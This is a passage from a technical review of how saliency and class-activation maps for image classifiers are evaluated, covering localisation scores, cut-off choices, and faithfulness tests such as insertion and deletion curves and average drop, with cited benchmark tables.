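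In the extended version of the paper, Choe and colleagues replaced MaxBoxAcc with MaxBoxAccV2, which averages over pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and accepts a box around any patch, not only the largest. They also stopped picking the training checkpoint with the best localisation score, because the early peaks were mostly noise. With these changes, all five later methods scored below CAM on average, by 0.5 points (CutMix) to 3.7 points (ACoL). With max scaling instead of min–max, CutMix scored 0.2 points above CAM and the other four still scored below it.

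More recent methods clearly outperform CAM. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) measured a MaxBoxAcc of 92.1% on the birds for SAT, a 2023 method built on a vision transformer, and 70.4% for CAM on an older type of network. On ImageNet, SAT scored 70.1% and CAM 64.1%. Some of SAT's gain may come from the network, but the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the gap of more than 20 points on the birds, because each method was scored at its best cut-off.

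### Who chooses the best cut-off?

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) still applies MaxBoxAccV2 to the bird photographs, searching the cut-offs in steps of 0.001. Murtaza and colleagues object that this search uses the annotations of the test images, which someone applying the method to new photographs wouldn't have. They measured the effect of choosing the cut-off on a separate validation set instead.

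With hand-drawn validation boxes, the drop was small for most methods. CAM fell from 70.4% to 69.2% on the birds, and on ImageNet the differences were less than one point. But ADL fell from 75.8% to 72.7% on the birds, which moved it from first to third among the four methods that share a network, behind Hide-and-Seek and ACoL. So even when every method has its own cut-off, the ranking can depend on which images are used to choose it.

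Murtaza and colleagues would prefer not to use hand-drawn boxes at all, and they tested automatic ones. With validation boxes from a detector trained to propose likely object boxes, CAM scored 68.9%, almost as high as with real annotations. Boxes from Selective Search, an older, untrained procedure that merges similar patches, overlapped the real ones poorly, and CAM's score fell to 22.8%. Most of that drop came from the cut-off, since the model chosen with the same poor boxes still scored 61.2% when they set the cut-off using the test annotations.

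The IoU a box needs to count as correct can also affect a comparison. When that threshold is 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.51 counts as much as a perfect one, while one with 0.49 counts as wrong. On ImageNet, SCM beats NL-CCAM in MaxBoxAcc, 61.8% to 60.6%, but has a slightly lower average IoU, 54.6% against 55.0%.

### Seven methods on skin images

In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy made a similar comparison with methods meant for explanation. The classifier separates melanoma from other skin lesions, and the test set has 500 images with outlined lesions. The comparison covers XRAI, LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients (IG) and three variants of IG. Blur IG and Guided IG change the integration path, and SmoothGrad IG adds SmoothGrad's averaging. The table gives the average IoU at three relative cut-offs.

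| Method | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Guided IG | 0.151 | 0.079 | 0.041 |
| Blur IG | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its IoU is 0.1565 at all three. Its rank rises only because the other methods' regions shrink. Plain Integrated Gradients still ranks last at all three cut-offs.

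Aksoy attributes LIME's constant score to its use of superpixels, but superpixels alone can't explain it. If they had different weights, the highlighted region would still change in steps as the cut-off moved. A constant score over 500 images suggests that LIME's maps had only two levels, in or out, before anyone applied a cut-off. If so, an earlier choice of how many superpixels to include had already fixed the region, and LIME's place in the table depends on that choice.

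To avoid picking one cut-off, Aksoy computes the IoU at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC-IoU}=\int_{0.05}^{0.95}\mathrm{IoU}(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

XRAI leads on this score with 0.184, followed by LIME with 0.141. The paper then expresses the effect of the cut-off as a relative difference, (AUC-IoU − IoU(τ))/IoU(τ), which is the basis for its headline claim that the choice of cut-off can alter rankings by "over 200 percentage points". For plain Integrated Gradients, the relative difference is −32.9% at a cut-off of 0.3 and +202.7% at 0.7, a gap of 235.6 points. But the relative difference doesn't measure rank, and this method ranked last at both cut-offs. The percentage at 0.7 is so large because the divisor is an IoU of only 0.02. Between the two cut-offs, the IoU fell by 0.07.

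The formula also gives a nonzero difference when IoU doesn't change with the cut-off. The interval from 0.05 to 0.95 is 0.9 wide, and Aksoy doesn't divide by that width. A method with a constant IoU of $c$ therefore gets an AUC-IoU of $0.9c$ and a relative difference of −10% at every cut-off, which is what the paper reports for LIME. Dividing by 0.9 would change LIME's −10% to zero but leave the order of the methods unchanged, since it raises all seven scores by the same factor.

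The signs of the differences are also easy to misread. A positive difference means that the method did worse at that cut-off than its AUC-IoU suggests. The gradient methods' IoU falls steadily as the cut-off rises, yet Aksoy takes their positive values at 0.7 to mean that they benefit from high cut-offs. These problems don't affect LIME's move from fourth place to first, which comes directly from the IoU values.

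Lesion size changes the ranking too. Blur IG has an AUC-IoU of 0.096 on both small and large lesions, but it ranks second of the seven methods on small lesions and sixth on large ones. Grad-CAM moves from sixth to third as its score rises from 0.046 to 0.171, which the $1/\rho$ limit predicts for a method whose regions are always broad. These results come from one classifier and one image collection, so this particular ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

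### Matching the size of the boxes

Qiu criticised a benchmark while also promoting a method, PACE. PACE multiplies the CAM map by a second map that scores how unusual each patch of an X-ray looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. Multiplying two maps with values between 0 and 1 tends to concentrate the result, so PACE draws smaller boxes than CAM at the same cut-off.

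The test uses 984 boxes that radiologists drew around eight kinds of finding in the ChestX-ray14 collection. The table gives the median size of the predicted box relative to the annotation, and the share of annotations that each method matches at three pass marks.

| Method and cut-off | Relative box size | IoU ≥ 0.1 | IoU ≥ 0.25 | IoU ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, 0.50 | 5.92 | 52.7% | 30.5% | 14.1% |
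| CAM, 0.70 | 2.09 | 58.8% | 37.3% | 7.1% |
| CAM, 0.75 | 1.45 | 58.6% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.50 | 2.80 | 56.9% | 35.3% | 12.3% |
| Grad-CAM, 0.65 | 1.36 | 57.8% | 35.4% | 5.3% |
| PACE, 0.50 | 1.40 | 63.6% | 41.0% | 9.7% |

Raising CAM's cut-off from 0.50 to 0.75 improves its score at the two looser pass marks but more than halves it at the strict one. The 0.50 cut-off does better on the strict test even though its boxes are a median of 5.92 times the right size. A box can reach an IoU of 0.5 only if its area is between half and twice the annotation's, so the 0.50 cut-off's successes on the strict test must come from images far from the median. These images probably show large findings, such as an enlarged heart, for which a big box is about right and a smaller one covers too little.

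At the shared cut-off of 0.50, PACE leads CAM by 10.8 points at the loosest pass mark. When Qiu sets CAM's cut-off so that its boxes are about as large as PACE's, the lead shrinks to 5.0 points, so about half of the original lead came from CAM's oversized boxes. PACE's lead over Grad-CAM shrinks much less, from 6.7 to 5.8 points, because Grad-CAM's boxes were already closer to the right size. Of the two older methods, Grad-CAM is 4 points ahead of CAM at the shared cut-off but slightly behind it at matched size. At the strict pass mark, PACE is 4.3 points behind CAM at the shared cut-off but 3.8 points ahead at matched size.

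On a second collection, CheXlocalize, the size effect works against PACE. The median box has 3.56 times the area of the annotation for CAM but only 0.76 times for PACE. A box as large as CAM's has an IoU of 0.28 if it contains the whole annotation, well above the pass mark of 0.1. PACE scores 5.6 points below CAM at the shared cut-off. When box sizes are matched, PACE scores 1.3 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

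### How much of the score is position?

Matching sizes does not show how much of a score comes from finding the disease. Lungs and hearts are in roughly the same place on every X-ray, so a large box near the middle will often overlap a finding. Qiu tested this by keeping each predicted box's dimensions and shifting it, placing it at random, or centring it in the image. For each finding, the highest score among these three controls is the baseline that a method should exceed.

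With a pass mark of 0.1 and all eight findings weighted equally, CAM scored 48.4% and its displaced boxes scored 37.1%. Boxes of the same size, placed independently of the disease, therefore earned about three quarters of CAM's score. On a looser test, which requires only a tenth of the predicted box to lie inside the annotation, a control passed for every enlarged heart. Qiu excluded enlarged hearts and counted wins on the other seven findings. On IoU, CAM reliably beat its controls on two of the seven, Grad-CAM beat its controls on four, and PACE beat its controls on six.

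Radiologists can beat such controls, so it is possible to pass the test. Qiu took the outlines that two separate groups of radiologists drew for CheXlocalize and scored each group against the other. The result again depended on size. One group drew smaller outlines, with a median of 0.68 times the area of the other group's. The smaller outlines beat their controls on seven of eight findings when scored against the larger ones, while the larger outlines beat theirs on four when scored against the smaller ones.

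### From region to box

When a benchmark scores boxes, the rule for drawing them can matter as much as the cut-off. The usual rule draws a box around the largest connected patch. Qiu tried two other rules at the same cut-off of 0.50, boxing either the patch that contains the map's highest pixel or all retained pixels. The scores are for a pass mark of 0.1.

| Rule | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
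| Largest patch | 52.7% | 56.9% | 63.6% |
| Patch with the highest pixel | 52.2% | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| All retained pixels | 50.7% | 55.7% | 44.0% |

PACE falls from first to last under either alternative, while the other two methods change little. PACE drops because its retained pixels are split among several separate patches. The box around all of them is 4.74 times as large as the box around the largest patch, compared with 1.31 times for CAM. Across 13 maps that Qiu tested, more fragmented maps were more sensitive to the rule, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Most of these maps derive from the same few networks, so the correlation may not generalize to other maps.

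Fragmentation can even make a box grow when the cut-off rises. The retained region can only shrink, but its largest patch may break up, and the box then moves to a different patch, perhaps a long, thin one, that is now the largest. When the cut-off rose from 0.50 to 0.55, 58% of the PACE boxes whose size Qiu could recover became larger, by a median factor of 1.85.

### What each remedy hides

Giving every method its best cut-off removes the advantage of a map that happens to suit a cut-off of 0.2. For the two bumps at the start, it correctly produces a tie. But the best cut-off depends on the pass mark. Among the three cut-offs in the table above, CAM's best is 0.70 when the pass mark is an IoU of 0.1 and 0.50 when it is 0.5. The maximum score also doesn't show how quickly the score drops on either side of the best cut-off. As Qiu varied the cut-off, PACE's accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 63.6%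 and CAM's only from 35.2% to 58.8%. A user who can't find the best cut-off may be better off with CAM.

Averaging over cut-offs accounts for that sensitivity. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports both numbers for several methods on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects.

| Method | IoU at the best cut-off | IoU averaged over cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.5% | 26.8% |
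| Grad-CAM | 44.8% | 25.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Layer-CAM | 54.0% | 26.6% |
| Region-CAM | 60.1% | 38.4% |

Layer-CAM beats plain CAM by 7.5 points at the best cut-off but scores the same when averaged across cut-offs. It combines maps from several layers, which leaves a few very strong pixels and many weak ones, so its highlighted region nearly vanishes at high cut-offs. If people can set a suitable low cut-off once and keep it, Layer-CAM's score at the best cut-off, 54.0%, is more relevant than its average. Region-CAM, the paper's own method, scores highest on both measures.

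A drawback of the average is that it depends on how the scores are spread as well as on their order. Over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, the wide bump averages 0.48 and the narrow one 0.44, although they rank the pixels identically. Taking the square root of every score in the narrow map would turn it into a bump with $\sigma=28$ and raise its average to 0.49 without adding any information about the object. Averaging also gives a cut-off of 0.9 the same weight as one of 0.2, even if nobody would use one of them.

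Matching areas removes the effect of size most directly. Qiu does this for the median box over the whole collection, but it is also possible image by image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses Relevance Rank Accuracy: if the annotation has $K$ pixels, it keeps the $K$ highest-ranked pixels of the map and reports the share $p$ that fall inside the annotation. This is an area cut-off that the annotation sets. Since both regions have $K$ pixels, they share $pK$ of them and their union has $(2-p)K$, so

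$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

A share of 0.8, for example, corresponds to an IoU of 0.67. No scaling rule that preserves the order of the pixels can change this score. But the benchmark supplies the size of the object, which a user looking at a new image doesn't know, so a method gets no penalty even if its default regions are six times too large.

### The best-overlapping map can be the least faithful

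*Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) points out that all of these scores depend on the strong assumption that the classifier bases its decision on the annotated object. If a classifier relies on the background instead, a map that correctly highlights the background will score badly at every cut-off.

Qiu measured how far overlap and faithfulness can diverge. For each X-ray, Qiu covered one cell of a 16 by 16 grid at a time with the image's mean value, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated the ranking of these changes with the ranking in each map. On the main network, the correlation was 0.22 for CAM, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE, the reverse of their order by overlap at the shared cut-off and the loosest pass mark. PACE came last on all three networks and on both collections of X-rays because half of its map comes from a network that the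 classifier never uses. Qiu therefore recommends PACE for finding the disease and CAM for learning what the classifier responded to.

A map can do well on overlap without using the classifier at all. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) tested 17 maps of a classifier that detects AI-generated product photographs, using 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area. Their best map only equalled a plain blob at the image centre on pixel average precision against the edited area. They then deleted the highlighted pixels and checked whether the classifier's score fell. Twelve of the 17 maps beat a random map, and the centre blob did not.

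## Does the retained region still support the predicted class?

The most direct check on a highlighted region is to hide the rest of the image and run the classifier again. Unlike a localisation score, this check does not require a person to outline the object, so a map is not penalised for highlighting background that the classifier uses.

### The test, step by step

1. Run the classifier on the full image and note the predicted class and its probability. Keep this class fixed in every later step.
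2. Take the region exactly as the figure displays it, after any patch selection or boxing, and measure its area.
3. Replace every pixel outside the region with the chosen fill, for example black or a blurred copy of the image.
4. Run the classifier again. Record the retained score, which is the new probability of the original class, and note whether another class now comes first.
5. Do the reverse: fill the region, leave the rest of the image visible, and record the score of the original class.
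6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for smaller and larger areas, and for control regions of the same area.

The class has to stay fixed because the classifier can confidently predict a different class for the masked image. If the prediction changes from "tiger cat" at 0.92 to "tabby" at 0.80, the retained score is the masked image's score for "tiger cat", perhaps 0.10. Step 4 records both the retained score and whether the original class still ranks first, because the score can fall from 0.92 to 0.40 without changing the top class if no other class exceeds 0.40.

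Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class $c$ for image $x$, and let $R_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked pixels. Write $x_{R_k}$ for the image with only those pixels visible and $x_{\setminus R_k}$ for the image with only the others visible. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the two standard measures:

$$\text{Sufficiency}_k=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{R_k}),$$

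$$\text{Comprehensiveness}_k=f_c(x)-f_c(x_{\setminus R_k}).$$

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value is good, meaning that the class has lost little probability. High comprehensiveness means that the class depended on the removed pixels. Sridhar and colleagues also call comprehensiveness "sensitivity", and they treat a low value as a strength of the classifier, since a robust classifier can do without a few pixels. A low value can therefore count against the map even when it is a good result for the classifier.

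Sufficiency can be negative when the mask hides evidence for a competing class. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the cat's region alone brings the "cat" output to about 1.0, and adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. Keeping only the cat hides the dog and gives a sufficiency of −0.4.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier gives an image's predicted class a probability of 0.92. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the values for random regions are averages over many draws.

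| Area kept | Retained score | Random region of equal area | Score without the region | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

The retained score is highest at 40% of the image, but this is weak evidence for the map because a random 40% already scores 0.70. At 20%, the retained score is slightly lower, but the evidence is much stronger because the region scores 0.50 higher than a random one. Without the control column, a reader would probably think the 40% region was the best supported.

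At 5%, a common display setting, the retained region does not support the predicted class on its own. Its score of 0.12 is barely above the random 0.08, and another class may well rank first. The pixels still contribute something, since hiding them lowers the class's score by 0.17, though a careful tester would compare that with hiding a random 5%. Captioning this region "what the classifier used" would be wrong, even though the map ranks the pixels quite well.

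Suppose the score without the 20% region were 0.88 instead of 0.20. The region would still be sufficient, but so would the rest of the image, so we could not say that the prediction depends on the region. This could happen because the image contains the object twice, because the background is enough to identify the class, or because the classifier gives this class to almost any input. The tester can check the last possibility by scoring an image that consists only of fill.

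Images with duplicate objects are easy to find. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) shows photographs of a basket of strawberries and a row of monitors. The paper's method looks for a small region that preserves the prediction, and this region tends to cover only one or a few of the objects. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the highlighted strawberry is the only one that mattered.

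### Real scores at 10% and 20%

The method, SEAMS, leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts a mask for each image over several hundred steps. The mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1. SEAMS keeps pixels with values near 1 and replaces those with values near 0 with a mixture of a distorted copy and a blurred copy of the same image. Each step changes the mask to keep the classifier's output close to the original output, with a penalty on the mask's size. Most mask values end up near 0 or 1.

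Trędowicz and colleagues compared SEAMS with nine other methods on ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They kept the top 10% or 20% of pixels in each map and filled in the rest with ROAD, which estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. The table shows the average probability (%) of the correct class for two vision transformers.

| Method | ViT-B/16, 10% kept | DeiT-III-B/16, 10% kept | ViT-B/16, 20% kept | DeiT-III-B/16, 20% kept |
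|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 58.9 | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| A-LRP | 54.8 | 50.6 | 71.8 | 76.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 49.6 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 45.1 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| C-LRP | 30.8 | – | 56.8 | – |
| Gradient × Input | 27.5 | 29.4 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 27.3 | 53.4 | 56.2 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 23.7 | 26.2 | 47.7 | 54.6 |
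| SmoothGrad | 14.3 | 13.5 | 38.8 | 41.9 |

DAVE and LeGrad are gradient methods for transformers, A-LRP and C-LRP pass relevance backwards through the layers, and iGOS++ and Extremal Perturbations also optimise a mask.

SEAMS leads in every column, but the size of its lead depends on the cut-off. On ViT-B/16, it is 17.8 points ahead of the runner-up at 10% and 4.9 points ahead at 20%. The runner-up also changes from DAVE to Integrated Gradients, which gains 24 points when the area doubles. On DeiT-III-B/16 at 20%, the lead over Integrated Gradients is not statistically significant. So the cut-off affects rankings by retained score as well as by overlap with a human outline.

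These averages don't predict the score of a single image well. For DAVE at 10%, the mean is 56 and the standard deviation is 34 points, so some regions keep nearly all of the probability and others lose nearly all of it. Anyone who publishes one highlighted image needs the retained score for that image.

SEAMS has an advantage on this test because it optimises something very close to what the test measures, yet more optimisation lowered its score. On 100 images, the retained score at 10% was 79.6% after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer runs give sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels. If a mask highlights much less than 10% of the image, the test has to fill the rest of the 10% with pixels that the mask had set close to zero, so the tested region is larger than the one highlighted in the picture.

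### Equal area is not always a fair control

In another experiment, Trędowicz and colleagues scored control regions on 100 images with a small vision transformer (ViT-S/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-Tiny). The scores are again average class probabilities in percent.

| Pixels kept | ViT-S/16, 10% | ViT-S/16, 20% | ConvNeXt-Tiny, 10% | ConvNeXt-Tiny, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS mask made for this network | 58.8 | 81.3 | 67.7 | 78.7 |
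| SEAMS mask made for the other network | 60.3 | 79.0 | 53.6 | 70.5 |
| Integrated Gradients for this network | 28.3 | 74.9 | 47.1 | 72.9 |
| Random scattered pixels | 51.6 | 66.1 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| Box at the centre | 13.5 | 33.7 | 17.4 | 38.3 |

On ViT-S/16, random scattered pixels keep 51.6% and the centre box keeps 13.5%, though both cover the same area. Scattered pixels sample the whole picture evenly, so ROAD can interpolate much of the image from them, while the box leaves it no pixels near the image's edges to interpolate from. This fill therefore makes scattered pixels a hard control to beat and the centre box an easy one. A fair control has the same spatial pattern as the map being tested, whether compact or speckled.

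On ViT-S/16, the top 10% of pixels from Integrated Gradients does far worse than scattered pixels but twice as well as the box. The top 20% does better than both. A tester could therefore report that the same map passes or fails by changing the area, the control, or both.

The second row of the table gives a reason to doubt that a retained score identifies what a particular network relies on. On ViT-S/16 at 10%, a mask made for ConvNeXt-Tiny kept slightly more probability than the transformer's own mask. Trędowicz and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that SEAMS does not merely exploit quirks of the network it was optimised on, which seems right. But in a separate comparison, the masks for these two networks overlapped little, with an average IoU of about 0.13. If quite different regions can pass on the same network, a region can pass without being the one the network used.

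*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) offers a control that matches both area and arrangement by using maps that the same method produced for other images. These maps have the right smoothness and spread of values. Because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, a map from another image will often cover part of the object by chance, so a map that outperforms it must contain something specific to its own image.

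Her test removes pixels in order of rank until the predicted class changes, then records the share of the image signal removed. When she removed the most important pixels first from images for VGG-16, about 4% of the signal was enough for every saliency method, so all the methods looked equally good. Only the comparison with borrowed maps separated them, because some kinds of map do more damage than others wherever they are placed. Speckled maps, for instance, create fine patterns that disrupt the network. With this correction, the methods ranked consistently whether she removed the most or the least important pixels first, which they had not done before.

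### Insertion and deletion curves

A single cut-off tests only one region. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two curves that repeat the test for regions of every size. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred image, restore the pixels from most to least important, and plot the class probability against the share of pixels restored. For deletion, they start from the full image and replace pixels with a constant value in the same order. A good map should make the insertion curve rise early and the deletion curve fall early.

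Let $R(a)$ be the top share $a$ of the pixels. The areas under the curves, or AUCs, are

$$\text{Insertion AUC}=\int_0^1 f_c\big(x_{R(a)}\big)\,da,$$

$$\text{Deletion AUC}=\int_0^1 f_c\big(x_{\setminus R(a)}\big)\,da.$$

Each point on the insertion curve is the retained score at one area cut-off, and each point on the deletion curve is the score with that region removed. The insertion AUC is therefore the average retained score over all area cut-offs. The two curves fill the removed pixels differently, so their values at 20% come from different experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares both curves with those for a random ordering of the pixels, which provides the same-area control at every cut-off.

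Papers can differ in which pixels they remove first, so readers should check the order before comparing results. Trędowicz and colleagues remove the least important pixels first in their standard "pixel deletion" test, so a higher AUC is better. By Petsiuk and colleagues' definitions, this test is closer to an insertion curve read backwards.

Insertion and deletion can rank maps differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a photograph contains two birds, and either one is enough for the class. One region covers a whole bird. Keeping it preserves the prediction, but so does removing it, because the other bird remains. A second region covers only the heads of both birds. Keeping the heads preserves less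 of the score, but removing them lowers the score more. The first region therefore ranks higher on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness.

Insertion and deletion can also rank methods differently in benchmarks. On ImageNet, *Fusion-CAM* reports an insertion AUC of 67.1% for its own method and 65.5% for Group-CAM, which masks the input with groups of feature maps. On deletion, where lower is better, Group-CAM does better, with 17.9% against 19.3% for Fusion-CAM. The paper then subtracts deletion from insertion to get an overall score, which puts Fusion-CAM first with 47.9 against 47.6 but doesn't show that the two metrics disagree.

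### Performance information curves

Kapishnikov and colleagues built a related test to evaluate XRAI. They also start from a blurred image and sharpen the most important areas first, but they replace area on the horizontal axis with an estimate of how much information the partly sharpened image contains. The estimate is the image's file size under lossless compression, divided by the file size of the original.

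Their reason is that some pixels are more informative than others. A few pixels along the outline of a cat can identify it, while the same number from a patch of fur may not. They also wanted to avoid penalising connected regions, since a grainy map can spread the same number of pixels over much more of the image. Grainy regions compress badly, so at equal area they usually fall further to the right on this axis.

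On the vertical axis, the accuracy information curve plots the share of images that the classifier still gets right, and the softmax information curve plots the median across images of the retained score divided by the original score. The table gives the area under each curve for ResNet50, a standard convolutional network.

| Map | Softmax curve | Accuracy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 |
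| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.315 | 0.392 |

The table includes two controls, a random map and an edge detector, which help interpret the other scores. The random map beats Gradient × Input, which shows that the method's area of 0.392 comes from a ranking worse than random. The edge detector beats Integrated Gradients with a black baseline on accuracy, even though it never uses the classifier. XRAI and Grad-CAM are clearly ahead of both controls and almost level with each other.

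The information axis makes it harder to locate a displayed region on the curve. A figure showing 10% of the pixels might correspond to 8% of the file size for one image and 25% for another, depending on texture and grain. The reader needs the masked image's file size to match the figure to a point on the curve.

### What one AUC conceals

In the invented example, we assume the score is 0.01 when the whole image is hidden, and we join the retained scores with straight lines. We call the example's map A and compare it with a second invented map, B.

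| Share of image kept | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Insertion AUC | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Maps A and B have equal AUCs, but when 5% of the image is displayed, map A's region is nearly useless and map B's is fairly good. At 20%, map A's region is better. About two thirds of map A's AUC comes from regions covering more than 40% of the image, which few people would display as a highlighted region, and only 2.5% comes from regions covering less than 10%.

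The SEAMS benchmark has the same problem with real maps. This table compares the retained score at 10% with AUCs over a wide range of areas. All values are percentages, measured on ViT-B/16 with the ROAD fill.

| Method | Retained score at 10% | AUC, keeping top pixels (higher is better) | AUC, removing top pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 56.4 | 76.7 | 64.7 |
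| Integrated Gradients | 51.0 | 83.1 | 51.2 |
| Gradient × Input | 27.5 | 79.6 | 55.1 |
| LeGrad | 26.0 | 71.3 | 23.2 |

SEAMS and Gradient × Input differ by less than one point in the AUC for keeping pixels, but by 47 points in the region that a 10% cut-off would display. Integrated Gradients has the best AUC for keeping pixels, but its 10% region ranks third in this table. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that most curves level off near the original probability once enough of the image is visible, so small differences when large areas are visible can outweigh large differences when small areas are visible. Maps with negative scores get an extra benefit because hiding their lowest-ranked pixels, which are evidence against the class, can push the probability above its original value.

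LeGrad has the worst 10% region in this table but the best result for removing pixels, while DAVE does well at 10% and has the worst removal result. This may again be partly due to how the pixels are arranged, because ROAD can fill scattered holes from their surroundings more easily than one large hole.

Insertion AUC can also favour maps that highlight more of the image. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), a paper on explaining video classifiers, shows this for masks whose values are nearly all 0 or 1. Suppose one mask highlights 5% of the image and another highlights 20%, and all the highlighted pixels are useful. After the first 5%, the smaller mask's remaining pixels are tied, so the test restores them in an arbitrary order. The larger mask still has useful pixels to add, so its curve rises faster from there. A method that highlights a small and sufficient region can therefore score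 lower on insertion AUC because of pixels outside that region. Deletion AUC doesn't reward mask size in this way.

An AUC is a reasonable summary of a whole ranking. For a figure, it is more useful to print the retained score at the displayed area and mark that point on the curve.

### Average drop and soft masks

Papers on class activation maps often report average drop instead. Let $y_i$ be the original score of the class for image $i$, and $o_i$ its score when the map masks the image. Over $N$ images,

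$$\text{Average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,y_i-o_i)}{y_i}.$$

A fall from 0.92 to 0.85 is a drop of 7.6%. The formula resembles sufficiency, but it divides by the original score, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.45. It also counts every increase as zero, so large gains on some images can't cancel losses on others. A companion measure, average increase, gives the share of images whose score rises.

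The more important difference is that *Fusion-CAM* uses a soft mask, multiplying each pixel of the image by its score in the map. A pixel with a score of 1 keeps its full brightness, and one with a score of 0.4 keeps 40%. *Fusion-CAM* applies no cut-off to the final map, so there is no retained region.

The two kinds of mask can give very different results. Suppose a map is 1 on a patch covering 5% of the image and 0.4 everywhere else. A relative cut-off of 0.5 shows only the patch. Multiplying the image by the map shows the entire picture, darker outside the patch, and the classifier may well recognise it. When Grabska-Barwińska scaled the brightness of ImageNet photographs, many classifiers still performed well on darker images. Multiplication can also err in the opposite direction, by dimming pixels that a cut-off would show at full brightness. With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, multiplication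 dims the pixels near the region's edge to about a fifth of their original brightness.

Average drop does not penalize a map for showing too much. As *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out, a map of all ones gets the best possible result because it leaves the image unchanged. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) made a similar point by comparing real methods with a trivial one it named Fake-CAM. The paper also proposed ADCC, a score that tries to fix this by combining average drop with measures of the map's complexity and stability.

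These properties affect how to read the *Fusion-CAM* experiment that varies the method's internal cut-off. The cut-off is a percentile applied to a Grad-CAM map, so a setting of 20% sets the lowest fifth of the values to zero. The method then merges the result with a map from Score-CAM, which masks the image with each feature map in turn and weights the feature maps by the resulting class scores. The table gives the results for ResNet50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

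| Internal cut-off | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.73% | 41.00% |
| 10% | 13.25% | 42.25% |
| 20% | 13.87% | 40.70% |
| 50% | 15.72% | 37.45% |
| 90% | 19.08% | 32.30% |

The recommended 10% cut-off improves average drop by only 0.48 points over no cut-off, and the paper gives no margin of error. Fusion-CAM's average drop stays below the 16.34% of Union-CAM, the next-best method, at every tested cut-off up to 50%, so the choice hardly affects the comparison with other methods.

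*Fusion-CAM* attributes the worse results at high settings to the loss of relevant pixels. That is plausible, but zeroing more values also tends to darken the masked image, and darkening any part of the image worsens average drop. A control map with the same total brightness would help to separate the two explanations. The 90% result also does not show how the classifier responds to a tenth of the image, because Score-CAM can bring back pixels that the cut-off removed from the Grad-CAM map. With most of that map gone, the average drop of 19.08% is close to the 20.13% of Score-CAM alone. To test whether a region drawn from the final map preserves the class, a user would have to apply the cut-off to that map, show the kept pixels at full brightness and run the classifier again.

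## Can the check itself mislead?

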